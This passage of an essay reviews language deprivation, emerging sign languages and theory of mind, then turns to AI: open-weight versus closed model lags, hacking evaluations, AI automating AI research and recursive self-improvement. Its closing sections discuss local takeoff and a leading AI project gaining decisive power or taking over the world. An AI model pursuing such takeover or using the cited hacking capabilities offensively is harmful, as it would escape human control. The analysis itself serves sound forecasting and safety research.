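Some of the older cases are partly legend. Itard mentions a girl whom villagers caught near Châlons in 1731 and whose education was a complete success. He thought she had done better than other wild children because she had lived in the woods with a companion. Archival research has since suggested a simpler explanation, that she already had a language. She was born among the Meskwaki people of North America in 1712 and lived wild in France only from the age of about nine. She later learned to read and write. The researcher who traced her origins also checked reports of wild children from 1304 to 1954 and accepted only hers as authentic.

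### Deaf people who met language late

Deaf children provide much better evidence, because most of those who go without language have families who feed them, play with them and love them. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who can't sign with them in their early years, according to *Language experience in LSF development*, a study of French Sign Language. A child who also can't hear speech may have no full language until she starts school or later. Some of these children develop gesture systems with their relatives, but a system with a few users supplies much less than a language shared by a whole community.

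Researchers can compare these children with deaf children of deaf parents, who learn to sign from birth. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. It reports that they all understood its basic word order almost perfectly. But those who had started after the age of 12 had trouble with the parts of signs that carry grammar, and often left them out. Even those who had started between four and six did worse on these parts than people who had signed from birth. Later research found lasting effects in other sign languages too. In tests that *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* summarises, late learners understood relative clauses and some kinds of question less well.

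Late learners of a second language also make mistakes, so these results could be due simply to age. In a 1993 study, Rachel Mayberry separated the effect of age from the effect of having no early language. She asked 36 deaf adults to repeat long, complicated sentences in American Sign Language. Of these, 27 were born deaf and had learned it as their first language, at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine had learned English as hearing children, lost their hearing in late childhood and then learned to sign. These nine did better than those who had started signing at the same age with no earlier language, so starting late mattered much less to people who already had a language.

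Deafness itself can't explain the difference. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* describes a later study in which Mayberry and Elizabeth Lock tested the English of three groups who had learned it as a second language. Deaf people who had signed from birth did about as well as hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language. Deaf people who had started signing late did significantly worse than both. Mayberry and Lock inferred that a child who learns any language early, spoken or signed, acquires a general ability to learn languages.

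A sensitive period is a time when the brain learns something especially easily. It is called a critical period if the opportunity is thought to end completely. In the classic example, from the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months. When they opened it, the eye was healthy but the kitten remained almost blind in it, because its brain lacked connections that early seeing would have preserved. The same treatment did not harm an adult cat.

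Something similar may have happened to Victor. *What Sign Language Reveals about the Critical Period* (2014) concludes that he would not have acquired French Sign Language, although he used objects to communicate in simple ways. This is an informed guess, because Itard never properly tested it. He worked at an institute for deaf children where pupils signed, but he concentrated on speech and writing.

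A few people have encountered their first language even later. *First-language acquisition in adolescence* describes E.M., a man born deaf in a rural area, who grew up without schooling or contact with other deaf people. He got hearing aids at 15, and the paper uses his later progress as evidence for a critical period. The interpreter Susan Schaller, however, wrote a book about teaching a deaf man of 27 to sign. At first he only copied her signs, without realising that they stood for things, but then he began to learn the names of things. Her account suggests that an adult can still grasp what language is for. It doesn't show that he could master the grammar, because Mayberry's late learners also communicated every day and still had gaps in theirs.

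### Understanding what others think

Late exposure to language also seems to delay theory of mind, which Heyes calls mind-reading. In the usual test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. Somebody moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the doll will look for it. A child who answers "the box" has not accounted for the doll's false belief. Most hearing children pass at four or five.

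Deaf children with hearing parents often pass theory-of-mind tests much later than hearing children. According to *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind*, some parts of the delay can last until age 12 or 13. It can last into adulthood for those with hearing parents, whereas those with deaf parents may eventually do as well as hearing people. Deaf children with hearing parents are probably delayed partly because they take part in less conversation at home. People rarely show their beliefs through their actions, but they talk about them constantly.

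The delay is also visible in the brain. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* tested 33 children aged 4 to 12, all fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve were deaf children who had first encountered it up to seven years late. While the children watched signed stories and a film, the researchers scanned a brain region above and behind the right ear that in adults responds specifically to other people's thoughts. This region was less specialised in the late signers than in children of the same age who had signed from birth. It resembled that of younger children who had been using language for about as long.

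An ordinary eight-year-old has had eight years of both growth and conversation, and the study separates the two. The brain region's development seems to have tracked conversation more than growth. This supports Heyes's view that children learn mind-reading from other people, although 12 children is a small group. Tomasello could reply that the late signers did develop the ability, and that the experience they missed only slowed its development.

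Other studies fit less well. In *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children*, Holmer, Heimann and Rudner (2016) found that theory of mind developed late in 13 Swedish deaf and hard-of-hearing children even though their signing was normal for their age. The children's theory of mind was related to their reading and working memory but not to their signing. A review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes a study which found that the age at which deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict their scores. But the researchers may have given that test in writing, so people could have failed it because they read English poorly.

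Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* that some of these differences between deaf and hearing children may have narrowed, because doctors now diagnose deafness earlier and hearing devices have improved.

### Whether people need language to think

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that thought does not require language. Their main evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some of them can no longer understand or produce sentences but can still do mathematics, reason logically, plan, find their way around and work out what somebody else believes.

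Brain scans of healthy people also show a separation between language and reasoning. A group of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, responds when people listen, read, speak, write or sign. These areas are almost inactive when people do sums, solve logical problems, read computer code or think about other minds, tasks that use other parts of the brain. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak almost normally but have trouble reasoning.

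Fedorenko and colleagues also cite deaf people who missed early language as evidence. These people can still learn mathematics, compare relations, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. But somebody had to teach them mathematics, so their learning it doesn't mean they would have invented it.

The linguist Jeffrey Watumull rejects the idea that language is a tool in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024). He compares language to art, which has no purpose, and holds that it creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. He relies on aesthetics and linguistic theory, so patients who still reason without language remain a problem for his view. He could perhaps reply that they have lost access to words but kept some inner form of language, though this would be hard to test. Some neuroscientists also question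 the brain-scan evidence for a compact language network. They think that language involves areas across the whole brain, which change with the context, and that the network looks compact because researchers average over many people and subtract one task from another.

A more important difficulty for children, it seems to me, is that patients with aphasia spoke normally for decades before their injury. They show that an adult can think after losing language, but not that a child could learn to think as well without it. These patients and children deprived of language differ most in how they understand other minds.

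| Ability | People who met language late | People who lost language as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Lasting gaps, even after decades of daily use | Severe loss |
| Mathematics | They can still learn it | Some can still do it |
| Reasoning about causes | They can do it, but some kinds of reasoning develop late | Some do it normally |
| Understanding others' beliefs | Often late, sometimes into adulthood | Some do it normally |

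Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and for reasoning are already separate in young children. But the evidence comes from children aged about four and older, and by four most children have been talking for two years or more. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language is a powerful way to pass on culture and that children without it lose a major source of information. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* lists gaps in general knowledge among the effects of language deprivation, along with delays at school and disturbances of thinking, mood and behaviour.

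### Missing knowledge or an undeveloped brain

These cases support the second premise of the cultural objection, that a human brain without its cultural inheritance gives a person little power. Victor could solve problems, but he lived on acorns, roots and raw chestnuts. Even deaf children in loving homes, with tools and people around them, fall behind if they can't take part in conversation.

But isolation can both deprive a child of knowledge and stop the brain from developing normally. If only knowledge were missing, late signers should catch up once they have access to it. They largely do in vocabulary and everyday communication, but not in grammar, even after 30 years, which suggests that the brain itself has changed. Yudkowsky told Chollet that brains rely on whatever childhood reliably supplies, and the results with late signers support his claim. A child without language has an unusual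 brain, so we can't use her achievements to judge how much an ordinary brain contributes to human power.

Franklin's men are better evidence on that question. Their case is less extreme, because they had grown up normally, knew a great deal, and lacked only the local knowledge. They still died where the Netsilik lived comfortably.

Drawing conclusions about machines is even harder. Artificial neural networks can also suffer from poor early experience. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto found that image-recognition networks trained at first only on blurred pictures never quite caught up, even after long training on sharp ones. But engineers who discover such a mistake can restart the training, and they can copy a network that turned out well, whereas Genie's childhood could not be repeated.

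Language models have had the opposite of Victor's upbringing. They get an enormous amount of language, but no company or physical world in the ordinary sense. The evidence from aphasia suggests that command of language doesn't by itself bring the ability to reason, but developers also train their systems separately on solving problems. An AI brought up this way would not share Victor's handicap, so we can infer little from his failure to speak about what such a system could add to human knowledge if it had to work alone.

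## Sign languages created by deaf children

Some deaf children who have no language to learn create one, so linguists can watch a new language form, which is no longer possible with speech. *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* points out that every spoken language is either thousands of years old or descended from one that is, whereas a new sign language can appear at any time.

Many deaf children with hearing parents grow up without a language. Their cases come close to an experiment, which no researcher could ethically run, on how fast human minds create culture. Some never meet another deaf person. Others meet and have to work out how to communicate with no older signer to copy. Children who join such a group later can learn from those already there. All of these children have modern brains, so comparing them helps to show what contact with other signers and a shared history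 add to what one mind can do alone.

The conditions were less controlled than in a laboratory. Missing language early in life can cause lasting deficits, and these children lived among people who had tools, money and gestures.

### What one child can invent

Homesign is the gesture system that a deaf child without access to a sign language develops with hearing relatives. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied it since the 1970s. *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that these children point at things, mime actions and gradually build up a stock of signs, although one might expect them not to communicate at all. According to *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide*, the children and their relatives negotiate these signs. When a relative misunderstands a gesture, the child changes it or gives it up.

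The children also combine gestures in a regular order. For example, a child might consistently point at a grape before making the gesture for eating. Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found similar patterns in American and Chinese children, who can't have learned them from one another. *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (Getz, 2015) adds that homesigners invent abstract grammatical categories.

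More recent work has found structure at a finer level. Signs are made of a limited set of handshapes and movements, much as spoken words are made of a small set of sounds that mean nothing by themselves. Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025), in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, compared the handshapes of homesigning children with those their hearing mothers made while talking. They concluded that children can lay the foundations of such a system without an adult model.

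Using the handshapes grammatically may take longer. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* describes a Nicaraguan homesigner between the ages of 7 and 12, whose handshapes followed regular patterns before he used them to mark grammatical distinctions. Adult homesigners generally mark some such distinctions, for example whether somebody moved an object or it moved by itself.

Homesign stays limited partly because only one person depends on it. Getz notes that hearing relatives rarely adopt the child's grammatical innovations. They also use the gestures only with the homesigner (*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*). So in a family of five, only four pairs of people use the system, all of which include the homesigner, and nobody inherits it.

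### How Nicaraguan Sign Language began

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Most families kept them at home, and the few schools and clinics took small numbers of children, who seldom met outside class. Deafness rarely passed from parent to child, so deaf adults had few deaf children to sign to. No sign language emerged. As evidence, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, cite the lack of language among deaf Nicaraguans who were over 45 at the time.

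An expanded school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, and a vocational school followed in 1981. According to Senghas and colleagues, the programmes had about 50 deaf pupils at first and more than 200 by 1981. Other accounts give different figures, perhaps because they count different schools. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives 251 deaf pupils for 1983, and *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* gives more than 400 for the same year.

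The teachers knew no sign language and taught in Spanish, with little success. But the children gestured to one another in the playground and on the buses, and their separate homesigns gradually merged into a common system. By the mid-1980s deaf adolescents were also meeting outside school every weekend. Each year's new pupils learned the signs from older pupils. By 2004 the language had about 800 signers, aged 4 to 45.

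Nicaraguan signers now furrow their brows to mark questions such as "who?" or "what?", as signers of many other sign languages do. This piece of grammar probably grew out of gestures that hearing Nicaraguans already used, rather than coming from foreign signers. *From Seed to System* reports that only a few of the earliest Nicaraguan signers had any contact with foreign signers, and that those few did not favour the furrowed brow. It became dominant among younger signers, who had learned mainly from their elders and from one another.

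Researchers group the signers into cohorts by when they joined the community. Changes in the grammar usually start among preadolescent children and spread to younger children, but not to adults. The youngest signers are therefore the most fluent, and the oldest still sign much as people did when the language was new. Researchers can reconstruct how the language developed by comparing signers of different ages.

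### Taking a movement apart

Somebody who rolls down a hill moves in a certain manner (rolling) and along a certain path (down). The two happen at once, and hearing people who gesture as they talk usually show both in one hand movement. Languages tend to express manner and path separately, as English does with "rolling" and "down".

Senghas and colleagues tested when Nicaraguan signers began to do this. They showed a cartoon to ten signers from each of three cohorts, all of whom had signed since age six or earlier, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. Each person then told the story to a companion. The researchers looked at every description that included both manner and path.

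| Group | Joined the signing community | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in separate signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers (gestures only) | – | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort | Before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort | 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort | After 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because one description can do both.

Separate signs are ambiguous, since "roll" followed by "descend" might mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers avoided this by repeating a sign, as in "roll descend roll", to show that the two happened together. Two signers in the first cohort and four in each of the others combined manner and path in this way. None of the hearing speakers gestured in a similar way.

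Because no adult gesture gave the children a model, Senghas and colleagues infer that children naturally tend to break what they see into parts and arrange the parts in a sequence. They also think that this ability fades with age. The first cohort were adolescents when younger children made separate signs the norm in the mid-1980s, and they never fully adopted the change. The numbers are small, however. Senghas and colleagues report significant differences between the hearing speakers and the later cohorts, but none between the first cohort and the second.

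Getz objects that separate signs are not yet a grammar, which requires parts that recur and combine according to rules. She points out that mature sign languages often put manner and path into one complex sign, whose parts signers can vary independently. She expects Nicaraguan signing to develop the same way, and sees a possible early sign of this in the third cohort, who used slightly fewer separate signs than the second. Her general point is sound, but a drop from 78% to 73% among ten people is too small to support the prediction.

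Homesigners already separate manner from path to some extent. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners put manner and path into one gesture for about half of motion events, showed only the path for about 35%, and seldom used a separate gesture for each. But they often followed a combined gesture with another that showed only the manner or only the path. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that researchers who re-examined the Nicaraguan recordings found the same mixed form, mostly in the earliest signing. So the founders of the language probably brought this habit from home, and later children came to separate manner and path fully.

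### Beliefs and hiding places

The two Nicaraguan cohorts also differ in abilities other than signing. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers in 2001 and tested signers again in 2003. Scientific American describes a task like the test with the doll and the marble, but with the story told in pictures, so it needed few words. To finish the story, the signer chose between a picture of a boy looking for a toy where he had last seen it and one of him looking where another boy had since moved it.

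Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for thinking or knowing, and they failed the test. Signers whose language developed over the two years got better at the test. The adults had spent more years watching other people than the adolescents had, so ordinary social experience had not been enough for them to pass.

The first cohort came fairly close to being a society of intelligent adults who hardly understand one another's beliefs. Such a society would count against Tomasello, so the cohort gives Heyes some support. But some of its members acquired this understanding within two years, as adults, so they must already have been close to it. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also warns that false-belief tests rely on language and measure only part of the ability to understand other minds.

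Research on homesigners suggests how much a person can understand about minds without a language. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) studied homesigners aged 25 or older. These adults could work out what someone in a different position sees and recognise that their own earlier idea had been wrong, but they had only a limited grasp of other people's false beliefs.

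Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, gave both cohorts two searching tasks. In one, they hid an object, then blindfolded the signer and turned her until she was disoriented. In the other, they rotated the hiding places while she was blindfolded. The second cohort, though about ten years younger, did better on both tasks. According to Medical Xpress' *Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), the second cohort did as well as American undergraduates, while the first scored between undergraduates and children.

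Pyers's explanation, reported in Discover's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, is that the first cohort had no consistent way to sign "left of". Across both cohorts, signers who marked left and right consistently also searched better when disoriented. This is a correlation, but a more specific one than we would expect from a general difference between the age groups. *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar finding from Istanbul. Homesigning children there did not use gestures for spatial relations, and did worse than hearing children on a spatial task that needed no language.

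All the Nicaraguan results come from one small community, so anything else that is unusual about its oldest signers could have affected every study.

### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã and Mundurukú of the Amazon speak languages without words for large exact numbers, and they have trouble matching sets of more than a few objects. But their daily life also gives them little reason to count, so the missing words may not be the cause. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, separated the two explanations by testing four deaf Nicaraguans in their twenties who had only homesign. All four had paid jobs and lived among people who count.

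They handled money competently and could say, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. They also did as well as hearing siblings and friends on mental rotation tests. When they retold short cartoons to a relative, they held up fingers to show how many things there were, but the number was often wrong, as when one man held up nine fingers for ten sheep.

Spaepen and colleagues then showed the homesigners cards with between one and 30 objects, gave them as long as they liked, and analysed the answers for sets of up to 20. The homesigners were always right with one, two or three objects, and right 44% of the time with more. Another task was to match a number, for instance by knocking on the researcher's fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. For numbers above three, the homesigners succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 91% for four hearing Nicaraguans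 who had not been to school and 94% for two deaf users of American Sign Language.

Spaepen knew no sign language and explained the tasks to the American signers with the same gestures she had used with the homesigners, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the homesigners' errors. Poor estimation doesn't explain them either. When people saw the cards for only a second or two and had no time to count, the hearing Nicaraguans got just 34% of the larger numbers right, hardly better than the homesigners' 31%, so the hearing group's advantage came from knowing how to count.

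The homesigners understood that a set has an exact size. When Spaepen put objects in a box and only stirred them, the homesigners almost always repeated the number she had shown. When she added or removed objects, they always changed the number, usually in the right direction. They could also match visible objects to their fingers one by one, but none of them thought of doing this with the knocks.

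People can think about the number thirty-seven and chimpanzees can't, but this result suggests that the human brain supplies only part of that ability. The homesigners had the idea of exact number but no reliable way to arrive at fifteen. Counting is a technique, and these four capable adults had neither invented it nor picked it up from the people around them. The sample is small, though, and a deaf person sees little of hearing people's counting, which is mostly spoken.

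### A village with its own sign language

Sign languages also begin outside schools. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* distinguishes languages that arise when deaf children from different places come together, as in Managua, from village sign languages, which arise in small communities where deafness is unusually common. Village sign languages have from a few signers to a few hundred.

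Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, in the Negev desert in southern Israel, is the best-known village case. It began about 90 years ago with four deaf siblings and their family. The village now has about 4,000 people, about 150 of them deaf, and many of the hearing villagers sign too. The linguist Wendy Sandler, who studies the language, writes in *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language* that she and her colleagues wrongly expected that, with adult models and so many signers, the complex grammar of established sign languages would appear very rapidly.

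The second generation of Al-Sayyid signers already had a regular word order. But *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* notes that they lack a device that many sign languages have, pointing a verb from one place to another to show who did something to whom. Israeli Sign Language, which is about as old but formed among deaf people from many backgrounds, has this device.

A similar delay occurred in a village in Turkey, where Central Taurus Sign Language is about 50 years old. According to *Thematic roles*, the first generation of signers seems to have had no consistent way of showing who acted on whom, although later generations had one. In Nicaragua, even the first cohort used word order to show this when a person acted on an object.

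One possible reason is that villagers know one another well enough to guess who hit whom, whereas strangers need the grammar to show it. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* describes the founders of the Nicaraguan language as a more varied group than the Turkish signers, which fits this explanation. Two or three languages of each kind are too few to confirm it.

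### What one person, a group and later learners added

A child on her own can produce signs, a regular order for them and the beginnings of a grammar, which supports the reply that culture rests on the human mind. No adult showed the children how to break a movement into parts, and chimpanzees have always lived in groups without producing a language. Senghas and colleagues conclude that their results conflict with any theory in which such features of language evolved only by cultural transmission, without shaping how children learn.

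The objector can answer that deaf Nicaraguans had the same brains before 1977 but had no language. The change came when the government opened schools, and hearing people provided the classrooms, the buses and the gestures that became the first signs. In a group, each child had many partners who needed the same signs. Fifty pupils can form 1,225 pairs, compared with the homesigner's four. But Al-Sayyid has far more pairs of signers than that and developed some kinds of grammar more slowly, so the number of pairs alone doesn't explain the difference.

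Later cohorts turned the founders' occasional habits into rules and had better ways to talk about beliefs and locations. This took only a decade or so, far less time than improvements in stone tools took. Language may be a special case, though, because people seem unusually well prepared to create it. The Polar Inuit, by contrast, went forty years without reinventing a kayak they remembered.

Nicaragua in the mid-1980s also allows a rare comparison between different learners in the same community. Adolescents and young children mixed in the same schools and used the same signs, and the young children improved the grammar. If the age difference is real, a mind with more of the relevant ability does add more to a shared culture, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the relevant ability was a talent for learning language, and it was strongest in the young children, who are worse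 than adolescents at almost every kind of reasoning.

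## How fast knowledge and capability spread between AI projects

Useful signs spread quickly among the deaf pupils in Managua because they could see one another signing, but AI companies try to hide much of what they discover. Hanson's case against a local takeoff depends on their improvements leaking anyway, faster than the leader can build on them. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, they had to argue from analogies. Several organisations now measure how many months the followers trail the leader, and some AI companies publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research.

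### How far behind the followers are

Most of these measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a company publishes a model's weights, every other project can use that model, so the best open-weight model shows how much capability has spread to everyone.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores on many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed model. The best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed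 model. According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

Even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them with the public tests in mind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because private testers often rely on outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may run them badly.

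Hacking skill matters especially here because Hanson's description of a local takeoff includes stealing resources. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the network attack. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model more broadly (CAISI, 2026), and Epoch AI has compared Chinese with American models since 2023. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results.

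| What the testers compared | Follower | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| General ability since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| General ability, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
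| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lags have no clear trend. Open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind in general ability, where Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months. In hacking they have narrowed the gap, which AISI measured at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

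AISI warned that its result doesn't predict what will happen after April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

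GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Epoch AI counts the model's lag from that date, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, which came out before the April jumps.

### How long anyone stays in front

The leading companies are much closer to one another than to the open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

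That count is of models, so it overstates how often the leading company changes. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the record from another OpenAI model, o1-mini. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then overtook o1, and OpenAI regained the lead about two weeks later.

Another ranking uses people's choices between two models' answers, rather than a fixed test, to give each model a rating like a chess player's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another in March 2026. On a chess scale, people would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. But ordinary users' preferences may not reflect differences that would matter in AI research.

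None of these measurements distinguishes leaks from parallel discovery. The two large jumps in hacking skill came in the same month from rival companies, which may have copied each other or had similar ideas and equipment. The distinction matters little for Hanson's argument, because nobody pulls far ahead in either case.

But a short lag doesn't rule out a local takeoff. In Bostrom's example of a moderately fast takeoff, the losing project is six months behind, about as far behind as open-weight models are now. Whether a six-month lead is enough depends on how much the leader can do in that time. At today's pace, a seven-week lead amounts to about two points on Epoch AI's index. If AI made research ten times faster, the same lead would amount to about 19 points, more than the best models gained in the past year. The followers could keep up only if better AI also shortened their lag. It might,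 since they would be using it too.

### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of this acceleration is already happening. The company rates its research and engineering tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's Claude models worked at level 4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

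Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled these figures from its own internal records, including Slack messages. More importantly, the share of tasks Claude does is not a measure of how much it speeds up progress, since it may have taken over the quarter of the work that mattered least or was already quick.

OpenAI has published less. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

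How much AI speeds up overall progress depends on the work it can't yet speed up. If writing code took half of an engineer's time, a machine that wrote it instantly would only double her output. Anthropic has run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that the company now produces code faster than its staff can review it.

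### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The most careful attempt to measure this feedback is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same computing power, and the more capable AI then helps to find better algorithms. Let *r* be the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, *e* the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index, and *c* the number of points gained per unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if

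*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They estimate *c* at about 6.5 from data on how capability rises with computing power. The condition then holds if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point of capability has to raise research effort by more than about 15%, the increase needed to gain the next point.

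They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points, and sixteen successive rises of 9% multiply to about four. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold.

At 9%, each point gained from outside, for example by buying chips, leads to a further 0.6 of a point, then a third of a point, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. On these figures, feedback more than doubles the gain from other inputs but would fade without them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because people judged their own productivity. They add that faster engineers don't raise research output in proportion.

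The result is also sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. But effort has probably grown faster too, as OpenAI's figure suggests, which would push the threshold back up. They conclude that the feedback is probably below the threshold today but is getting stronger and might cross it soon.

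*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which independently derives a similar threshold, argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company can make fast progress by buying more chips, and a loop already above the threshold can look slow if each improvement takes a long time to feed back into research.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes the whole 1.8 times more efficient, and no improvement to it can more than double the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving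 slowly at everything else. Such a system would be unlikely to take over the world unless skill at programming were enough.

Their model doesn't include competitors, so it applies equally to one company or several. If every leading company's loop crossed the threshold at about the same time, Hanson would be right that feedback doesn't favour any one of them. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power. A company that crossed the threshold even a few months before the others might gain a great deal in that time.

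### What could make the lags grow

Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. If companies held back more of these models, the measured lag could stay the same while the real lag grew.

Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws before releasing it publicly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing suggests that a few organisations with a better model can do a lot before anyone else has it, though in this case they used it for defence. Open-weight developers have also begun to delay releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly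 as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

A released product also reveals only part of how it works. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible, since the public versions of the best closed models have safeguards that block much hacking work, leaving imitators few such answers to train on. An improvement that affects only training, such as a more efficient algorithm or a better way to choose data, may be even harder to infer from the product.

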